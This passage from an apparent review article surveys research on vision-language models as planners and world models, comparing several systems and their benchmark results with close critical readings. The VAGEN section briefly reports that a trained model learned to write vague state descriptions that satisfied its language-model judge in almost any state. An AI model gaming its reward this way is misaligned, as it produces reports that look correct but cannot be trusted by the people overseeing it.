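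Missing relations remained the main weakness only for Qwen3-VL. GPT-5.2 was at least as accurate about the starting facts as about the goal. Describing the scene first helped Qwen3-VL, while GPT-5.2 did as well or better writing the file directly. Judging each fact in a separate call, which is close to ViPlan's method, helped neither model.

The title's claim that VLMs cannot plan goes too far. The direct planner had to output only actions, and He and colleagues capped each output at 1,024 tokens. They acknowledge that the lack of reasoning tokens probably explains its low scores. Written reasoning greatly helped GPT-4.1 as a direct planner in ViPlan, and some newer models plan well from pictures of blocks. He and colleagues' result is better evidence about models with little room to reason, which do benefit when a program does the search.

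### Reading the state and searching in a simulator

A formaliser needs someone to write the action rules. SYMBOLIZER, Azirar and colleagues' system, replaces the rules with a simulator. The VLM first lists the objects in the scene and their types. It then fills in a template for the facts using only the names it has listed, so it can't write "red block" in one fact and "red square" in another, or put a cupboard where the predicate needs a block. A few solved examples show it how to use the template.

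The simulator is the transition function T. Given the current state, it returns the state each available action would produce. A search program ranks states by how many goal facts are true and breaks ties in favour of states with new combinations of facts.

In the three-block problem worked by hand earlier, the detour (P to C2) and the shortcut (P to C4) at first give the same count of goal facts. The program keeps both states and simulates another move from each. Moving R to C1 after the detour brings the count to five, while no single move after the shortcut does. The search finds the right route even though nobody wrote down the rule that a block must be clear before it can move.

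Azirar and colleagues compared this search with a direct planner that used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in six domains of their own. The direct planner solved 12% to 44% of the problems, depending on the domain, and SYMBOLIZER solved 60% to 100%. When they had a VLM rate the states instead of counting goal facts, the results were identical in five of the six domains.

The direct planner in those tests had to write its whole plan from the first picture. When it gets a new picture after every move, as in ViPlan, the advantage of external search shrinks to at most eight points on the simple and medium Blocksworld splits, but is still 32 points on the hard one.

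In ViPlan's household tasks, SYMBOLIZER solved 92%, 88% and 40% of the problems on the easy, medium and hard splits. The best direct planners in the original benchmark scored 92%, 52% and 36%, so the only clear gain was on the medium split. However, Azirar and colleagues supplied the household starting states and goals as text rather than pictures. The scores therefore show that the system can turn text into facts and search over them, but they are little evidence of how well it interprets images of a room.

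SYMBOLIZER did worst in simulated kitchens, where objects are small and hard to tell apart, and solved 60% of the problems there. It also had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi when it had to identify disks by size instead of colour. It could also misread a goal, but it reads each goal only once, so a larger and more expensive model could do that step.

The biggest practical obstacle is the simulator, which must already contain a drawer and its contents to predict what opening the drawer does. In a benchmark, the simulator already contains them. For a real kitchen, someone would have to build the scene, and any mistake in it would make T wrong too. Azirar and colleagues leave real robots and partly hidden scenes to later work.

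### Holding several possible states

A formaliser and SYMBOLIZER each produce only one reading of the scene, which is a problem when an important fact isn't clear from the picture. If a bowl is out of sight, a single state still has to place it somewhere or treat it as not being inside anything.

Azran and colleagues built RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning) to keep several possible states at once. Their system asks the VLM about each fact and lets it answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". Instead of taking only the answer, the software reads the probability that the model gave to each word. If "unknown" is the most likely, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, its probability is

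p = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no).

The program combines this with its earlier belief b by adding log-odds:

logit(b_new) = logit(b) + logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Two readings of 80% each in favour of a fact give a belief of 94%. An "unknown" reading has a logit of zero, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

The program then multiplies the probabilities of the separate facts to get the probability of each state, and rules out impossible states, such as those with one object in two places. It collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ. Suppose a bowl has a 50% chance of being in a closed cabinet and the robot has a 70% chance of holding a book. The four possible states have probabilities of 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. With θ = 0.6, the program keeps only the two states in which the robot holds the book. With θ = 0.8, it needs a third, so the plan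 must also work in a case where the robot isn't holding the book.

The last step uses a conformant planner, which looks for one series of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. When the bowl is hidden, a program with a single state may send the robot straight to it. That plan fails, the next picture still doesn't show the bowl, and the program makes the same plan again. If the set also includes the state with the bowl in the cabinet, the plan has to open the cabinet first. This takes two extra actions if the bowl is elsewhere, but the plan works either way.

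In another task, a radio behind the gripper made it look as if the robot was already holding a book. RoVLaP's plan began with placing the book on the shelf and only then fetching it. This works only because, under the rules, trying to place an object the robot isn't holding has no effect. Fewer plans of this kind would work if failed attempts broke things.

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on ViPlan's household tasks with GPT-4.1, after removing the text about hidden objects. The table gives the results for the simple, medium and hard splits.

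| Measure | Direct planner | State reader | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 20 / 7 / 33 | 40 / 21 / 0 | 87 / 57 / 67 |
| First plan valid (%) | 47 / 0 / 11 | 40 / 50 / 22 | 67 / 50 / 22 |
| Plans made per task | 7.3 / 15.0 / 17.4 | 4.4 / 6.4 / 10.3 | 2.3 / 1.5 / 1.9 |

The hard-split percentages are consistent with RoVLaP completing six of the nine tasks and the state reader completing none. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. RoVLaP's first plan was valid no more often than the state reader's on the medium and hard splits, so its advantage there must come from later steps, when it combines evidence from several images and doesn't change its plan after every contradictory reading.

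These results cover only part of the benchmark because Azran and colleagues left out the task types on which the conformant planner sometimes returned no answer. The running time of such planners can grow exponentially with problem size. RoVLaP also treats errors about different facts as independent, and it doesn't choose actions to gather information, as a person would by looking in the cabinet.

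Azran and Keren tested the same idea on photorealistic pictures of blocks, where the uncertainty comes mostly from misreading the picture. Their program looked for the largest θ that still allowed a plan. With GPT-4.1 as the reader, the success rate was 16.7% for plans made from the single most likely state and 32.6% for plans made from several likely states. Loosening the constraints on which states are possible lowered the success rate by 16.2 points, which erased the gain, so in Blocksworld considering more states helped only when the program could discard the impossible ones.

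### What people have to supply

All three designs move work from the model to whoever sets up the system.

| Design | What the VLM produces | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Formaliser | objects, starting facts and goal | predicates, action rules, an example of the file format |
| SYMBOLIZER | objects, facts and goal | predicates, solved examples, a simulator |
| RoVLaP | a probability for each fact | objects, predicates, action rules, labelled boxes around the objects in the picture |

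A language model can write some of the planning rules. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL rules for 41 actions from short descriptions. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors, 56 of them factual. For instance, the rule for picking up an object left out the condition that nothing else be on top of it. The students explained the factual errors in ordinary language, and GPT-4 corrected all of them after 59 messages.

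With the corrected rules, Fast Downward solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the delivery tasks. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. Guan and colleagues also tried a version of the loop that Kambhampati, a co-author, later promoted, in which GPT-4 made the plans and a checking program reported unmet preconditions up to eight times per task. This solved 48% of the household tasks and 33% of the delivery tasks, and it often failed because GPT-4 kept repeating the same plan. For a model as bad at search as GPT-4, leaving the search to a program worked much better than correcting the model's plans.

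The symbolic planner also made odd choices, such as putting a knife on a toaster, that GPT-4 rarely made. GPT-4's plans followed requests that the predicates couldn't express, such as bringing the fork before the plate. But Guan and colleagues gave the planner a perfect starting state, so the 95% doesn't include errors from reading a picture.

### Letting the VLM use the simulator

If a simulator is available, the VLM could also choose which actions to try in it. Qian and colleagues tested this with nine VLMs on four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. At each turn, the model could either act or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The copy's predictions were always right, so any failure came from how the model used it.

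The table shows how often some of the models used the copy at least once in a task and their average success rates, both in percent.

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 35 | 27 |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and the gains were small. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and lost eight points. GPT-5 gained the most on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, from 6% to 14%. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

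The models that called the simulator most often in a task also tended to fail the task. Hard tasks may cause both the frequent calls and the failures, but in failed attempts the models also got stuck in loops and made new plans without acting on them. They tended to simulate one favoured action to confirm it instead of comparing several. On questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it.

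Unlike these models, SYMBOLIZER's search program simulates the alternatives systematically and remembers the results. The two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much this helps. Qian and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, and a model that searches better in its own reasoning may make better use of a simulator. They doubt that prompting can teach a model when to simulate, and suggest training it with the simulator as a tool.

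## Training models to predict and track states

Vision-language models may predict transitions badly because their training included few examples of the task. More training can supply these examples, but a model that improves only on the questions it was trained on has not gained much of a world model, because a transition function should also help with other tasks in which actions change a scene. In earlier experiments, training on board reading improved one model's later steps in the same games but made it worse at reading other pictures, and training on swaps in text did not help another model follow swaps in pictures.

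Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WOVEN*, tested transfer on a much larger scale, with 26 outside benchmarks.

### Hiding one part of a transition

Fan and colleagues treat every change in a scene as a triple (s, a, s′): the state before, the action and the state after. A question leaves out one part, and the model has to infer it from the others. Four of their eight question types, applied to the three-block problem, would look like this:

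| The model gets | It must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s and a | s′ | How do the columns look after purple moves to C4? |
| s and s′ | a | Which move turned the first picture into the second? |
| a and s′ | s | How did the columns look before purple moved to C4? |
| a, s′ and another action | the result of the other action | How would they look if yellow had moved to C3 instead? |

In two more types, the model predicts how a passive event, such as something falling, will turn out, with or without a hint naming the physical principle. In the last two, it gets video frames out of order and has to sort them or pick the frames just before and after a given one.

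Real video seldom shows two different actions from the same starting point, so Fan and colleagues used Wan2.2, an open video generator, to make several videos from one starting frame, each with a different action. In the resulting multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers usually come from the other videos, so the options show the same place and look equally real. The right answer is whatever the generator produced for the given action, which may not match real physics. But people chose it 92.3% of the time, so the videos mostly match what people expect.

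Each question is labeled with a scene type (20 in all, such as kitchen or park), an action type and a question type. The five action types are passive events, camera movement, inspecting an object, moving through a place and handling objects. Changing one label while keeping the other two fixed shows which one matters for transfer.

### High scores that drop when the scene changes

Among 38 models without this training, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) scored highest, at 65.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from 2025, scored 26.4%, about the same as guessing among four options. After training on all 22,728 training questions, it scored 89.3%. It also scored 88.2% on restaurants and beaches, which were not in the training data.

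In another test set, Fan and colleagues changed the layout or appearance of the starting scene but kept the action and the question the same. A model that has learned only the typical effect of an action should do badly here. The trained model got 38.3% right, up from 21.1% before training, while people got more than 97%. GPT-5.4 scored 62.7% when the layout changed and 95.5% when the appearance did. Part of the small model's 89.3% therefore probably comes from having learned how these generated videos look and usually turn out.

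### Transfer to other benchmarks

Of the 26 outside benchmarks, 22 involve a change in a scene. The other four cover static perception or general questions about videos. Fan and colleagues counted a benchmark as improved if the score rose by more than two points.

Training on the full set improved 12 of the 26. The largest gain was on SAT, a spatial-reasoning benchmark, from 37.3% to 61.3%. On WM-ABench, the benchmark of simulated pushes and drops, the model's score rose from 31.0% to 39.8%.

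The researchers also divided the training data into 11 subsets of about 2,000 questions, each with one type of action and one family of question types. Training on the best subset for each benchmark improved the model's score on all 22 benchmarks that involve change, by up to 27.3 points (on SAT). But these gains come from several models, and the single model trained on everything improved on only 12. Picking the best of 11 results also tends to select lucky ones. On the other four benchmarks, the best subset gained at most 1.4 points, so luck probably doesn't explain gains of ten points, though it may explain some of the smallest.

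Fan and colleagues argue that the subsets teach a common ability, because those that raised the WOVEN score more also raised the outside scores more (r = 0.86). But the subsets fall into two groups, with WOVEN gains of 6 to 9 points and 20 to 25 points, and a difference between these groups could produce most of the correlation.

A replacement experiment gives better evidence. The researchers replaced part of a benchmark's own training data with WOVEN questions, keeping the total at 2,000 questions. On three benchmarks, replacing 30% to 50% of the data left accuracy about the same, and accuracy was higher than when they deleted the same share without replacing it. So WOVEN questions must teach something those tasks need.

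### What did not carry over

The table shows, for five of the subsets, how many percentage points training on that subset added to the untrained model's scores. WorldPrediction and ActionEQA are outside benchmarks about an agent's actions and their outcomes.

| Subset | WOVEN test | Finding neighbouring frames | Changed starting scenes | WorldPrediction | ActionEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera movement, cause and effect | +22.9 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +2.4 | +12.5 |
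| Inspecting objects, counterfactual | +25.1 | +1.3 | +3.2 | −5.1 | +12.5 |
| Handling objects, cause and effect | +19.9 | +2.3 | +23.2 | +8.1 | +11.6 |
| Handling objects, counterfactual | +21.3 | +2.9 | +20.2 | +7.7 | +9.8 |
| Passive physical events | +9.4 | −1.5 | +29.9 | −10.2 | −1.7 |

Training on how objects fall and collide did not help the model predict the effects of an agent's actions, and it considerably lowered the model's WorldPrediction score. One subset of the training data on agents' actions also lowered that score, by 5.1 points.

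Only training on questions about the order of events improved the models' skill with order. Training on each of the four subsets with such questions raised accuracy at finding neighbouring frames from 25.7% to between 55.6% and 58.7%, while training on the other seven barely changed it. Even among order tasks, training on sorting frames did not improve accuracy at finding neighbouring frames, or vice versa.

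Training subsets with the same family of questions tended to help the same benchmarks, whereas subsets that shared only an action type were no more similar in their effects than unrelated subsets. Training on larger changes, such as handling objects rather than moving the camera, made the model more robust to changes in the starting scene.

Fan and colleagues turned these findings into a recipe and tested it on benchmarks they had not used to derive it. On questions about agents' actions, the model scored 31.1% before this training. After training, it scored 37.9% with the recipe's mixture, 36.4% with an unselected mixture and 33.2% with a mixture heavy in passive events, each averaged over eight training runs. Most of the gain therefore came from training on transitions at all, and choosing the questions added 1.5 points.

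### Predicting changes in words

WOVEN trains a model to choose among given answers, whereas the VLWM (Vision Language World Model) that Chen and colleagues built at Meta writes the transitions itself. Its training data come from 180,000 videos, mostly of people following instructions. A captioning model described segments of each video, and a language model then used the captions to write the goal, the starting and final states, and each action with its effect. For instance, heating a skillet changes it from cold to hot. VLWM is given only the beginning of a video and learns to produce the rest of this text, one token at a time.

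The model can write out one plan and stop there, or it can search. To search, it writes several candidate plans together with the changes it expects. A separate language model, the critic, rates how far each imagined outcome is from the goal, and the system picks the plan with the lowest cost C. Part of the critic's training uses altered plans, which need no human ratings. From these it learns that

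C(plan with a sensible next step) < C(plan) < C(plan with an irrelevant step),

and that a plan with its steps shuffled should cost more than the original. Other training data come from existing collections, including pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same request.

After further training on two collections of instructional videos, VLWM predicted the next three steps exactly in 27.9% of cases on one collection, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system. On the other, it was slightly worse at predicting four steps (7.2% against 7.4%).

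Chen and colleagues also had people choose between plans from different systems and computed Elo ratings, as in chess. VLWM with search scored 1261, Llama 4 Maverick 1099 and VLWM "System-1" 992. They attribute the 27% difference between the two VLWM ratings to search. But the lower-rated version used the plan to which the critic gave the *highest* cost, so the comparison is between the plans the critic rated best and worst. The result shows that people's preferences broadly match the critic's ratings, but the difference probably overstates the advantage of search over generating a single plan.

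The written state changes helped the critic find the point at which a plan reached its goal. It was right 96.9% of the time with them and 88.1% without them. On first-person kitchen videos, which it had not trained on, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. None of these tests measured whether the changes VLWM predicted actually happened.

### Answering questions about the future

In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict only the facts a planner needs. They started from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter Google VLM that could already answer questions about a picture. Their version also receives a series of robot movements, converted into vectors that the language model can process like words. It answers a yes-or-no question about the scene after those movements, such as whether two blocks will be touching. Each answer is in effect a predicate, so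 the model acts as a transition function that returns one predicate at a time.

To plan, the system needs a list of questions Q, the answers A* that would mean success, and a weight W for each. A series of actions a from state S has the value

V(S, a) = Σᵢ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ* | S, a, Qᵢ).

For simple tasks, the program samples many sequences of movements and concentrates on those with the highest values. For harder tasks, it starts with movements from a separate network trained to imitate an expert, then adjusts them step by step to make the desired answers more likely.

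This adjustment raised the imitating network's average success rate from 14.4% to 81.6% in one robot simulator and from 45.3% to 76.0% in another. A rival method, which generated a video of the outcome and asked a VLM questions about it, did worse on every task. Berg and colleagues also trained the model on recordings of poor or random movements, since a world model can learn from the effects of failed actions too. This made the predictions slightly more accurate.

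The adjustment still helped in some unfamiliar scenes. With new combinations of block colours and shapes, success at pushing blocks rose from 54% to 86% and from 54% to 78%. With new background colours, success at stacking rose from 62% to 72% and from 50% to 70%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the smaller stacking gains are less certain. These tests changed how the scene looked, but not the simulators or the kinds of action.

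The training answers came from the simulator's record of object positions, which isn't available in a real room. Berg and colleagues found that strong VLMs could work out the answers from pictures with 87% to 92% accuracy.

### Rewarding correct descriptions of the state

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to describe the state while it acts. The five tasks were Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake, finding objects in a simulated home, controlling a robot arm, and redrawing a picture in code. The researchers compared versions that differed in what, if anything, the model had to write before each action.

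The scores below run from 0 to 1. For the first three columns they are success rates.

| What the model writes before acting | Sokoban | Finding objects | Robot arm | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| The current state | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| The predicted next state | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
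| Both states | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Both, with a reward for accuracy | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Describing the current state helped most when the model had to find objects, because the camera shows only part of the home. Predicting the next state helped most with the robot arm, where the prompt already listed the objects' positions, so the model had less to read from the picture. GPT-5, without this training, averaged 0.75 over the five tasks.

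The last row adds a reward at every turn t. If ŝ is the state the model describes and s the true one, the reward is

r = 0.5 · match(ŝₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 · match(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁),

where a language model judges the match, sometimes with the help of fixed rules. Wang and colleagues also changed how training shares out credit between turns, so the gain in Sokoban from 0.61 to 0.79 doesn't come from the new reward alone. In some cases, the model learned to write vague descriptions that satisfied the judge in almost any state.

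On stacking, one of the robot-arm tasks, the model succeeded 63% of the time with free reasoning and 88% when it wrote both states. All the stacking scores are multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were only eight test problems, so the difference may be five successes against seven. The tests used new scenes but the same five kinds of task as the training, so they provide no evidence of transfer to other tasks.

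How the model described the state also affected its score. In Sokoban, it scored 0.61 with ordinary sentences, 0.49 with a grid of symbols and 0.28 with coordinates. Coordinates are more exact, but this small model was bad at working them out from a picture.

### Pictures in pre-training, blocks in text

All these methods train on transitions directly. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, examines whether ordinary pictures improve planning even when the problem contains no picture.

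The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes. Each model received up to 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with their accompanying text. For one model in each pair, they replaced every picture with meaningless padding of the same length. The text, its order, the amount of training and the settings were identical, so any difference between the two models must come from the content of the pictures or from chance.

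The planning test was a text version of Blocksworld, with 491 problems that require stacking separate blocks into a tower. The largest models, with 3 billion active parameters, wrote four answers to each problem. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6%, and the one trained with padding solved 21.0%. These rates work out to 67% and 50% on problems with three or four blocks, and 17% and 13% on problems with five to twelve. The two models had nearly the same average scores on general language tests (46.3 and 45.8), so the pictures did not simply produce a better language model overall.

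The size of the effect is uncertain because Wu and colleagues trained each model only once and scores fluctuated during training. The padding model went from solving 5.9% of the problems shortly before the end of training to 21.0% at the end. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since the picture model was ahead at 12 of 13 checkpoints, by 5.2 points on average. At the second-largest size, however, both models scored 8.3%.

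The two models also failed differently. The padding model wrote 1,121 legal plans that missed the goal, often because they stopped too early, while the picture model wrote 523. The picture model broke a precondition in 882 plans, compared with 427 for the padding model. Typically it put block a on b too soon, and then could not pick up b to put it on c. Its plans more often continued towards the full tower, which gave it more chances to make an illegal move. The pictures seem to have helped it keep working towards the target arrangement, but it did not learn from them to check whether a block was clear.

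### Better reading or better prediction

Training of this kind could raise scores by improving how a model reads scenes rather than how it predicts changes. *MobileWorldBench* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking yes-or-no questions about the phone screen that follows an action, such as a tap. Qwen3-VL-8B got 94.9% right when it could see the next screen, but only 67.3% when it had to predict it from the current screen and the action. Training on phone-screen transitions raised the second score to 71.4%, while people scored 84.4%. Since the model could already read screens well, the gain more likely came from better prediction.

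The same question can be asked of the other cases of transfer:

| Training | What else improved | Could better reading explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| WOVEN | Spatial, physical and agent-action benchmarks | Partly at most, since scores for static perception did not rise |
| Questions about the future | Robot tasks with new colours and backgrounds | Unlikely, since the planner compares actions from the same picture |
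| Phone transitions | Web navigation | Unlikely, since the model already read screens well |
| Pictures in pre-training | Blocksworld in text | No, since the test has no pictures |

WOVEN is the hardest case to judge because its questions often require a model to tell similar pictures apart, which was also a weakness of the models in WM-ABench. Practice at comparing pictures might therefore account for some of the gain. Fan and colleagues ran a control that kept the format of the questions but shuffled or mirrored the transitions. It did not produce the same gains on the outside benchmarks, so practice with the format alone is not enough to explain them.

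WOVEN's benchmarks mostly measure answers, and a model that predicts better may not act better. Li and colleagues tested both prediction and action. They had Qwen3-VL 235B propose several actions on a simulated phone and choose among them using a predicted result for each. The agent completed 46.9% of its tasks without this step, 50.8% when Qwen3-VL 235B also made the predictions, and 54.3% when the much smaller trained model made them. The same trained model raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on websites from 45.4% to 49.3%, although this training included no web tasks.
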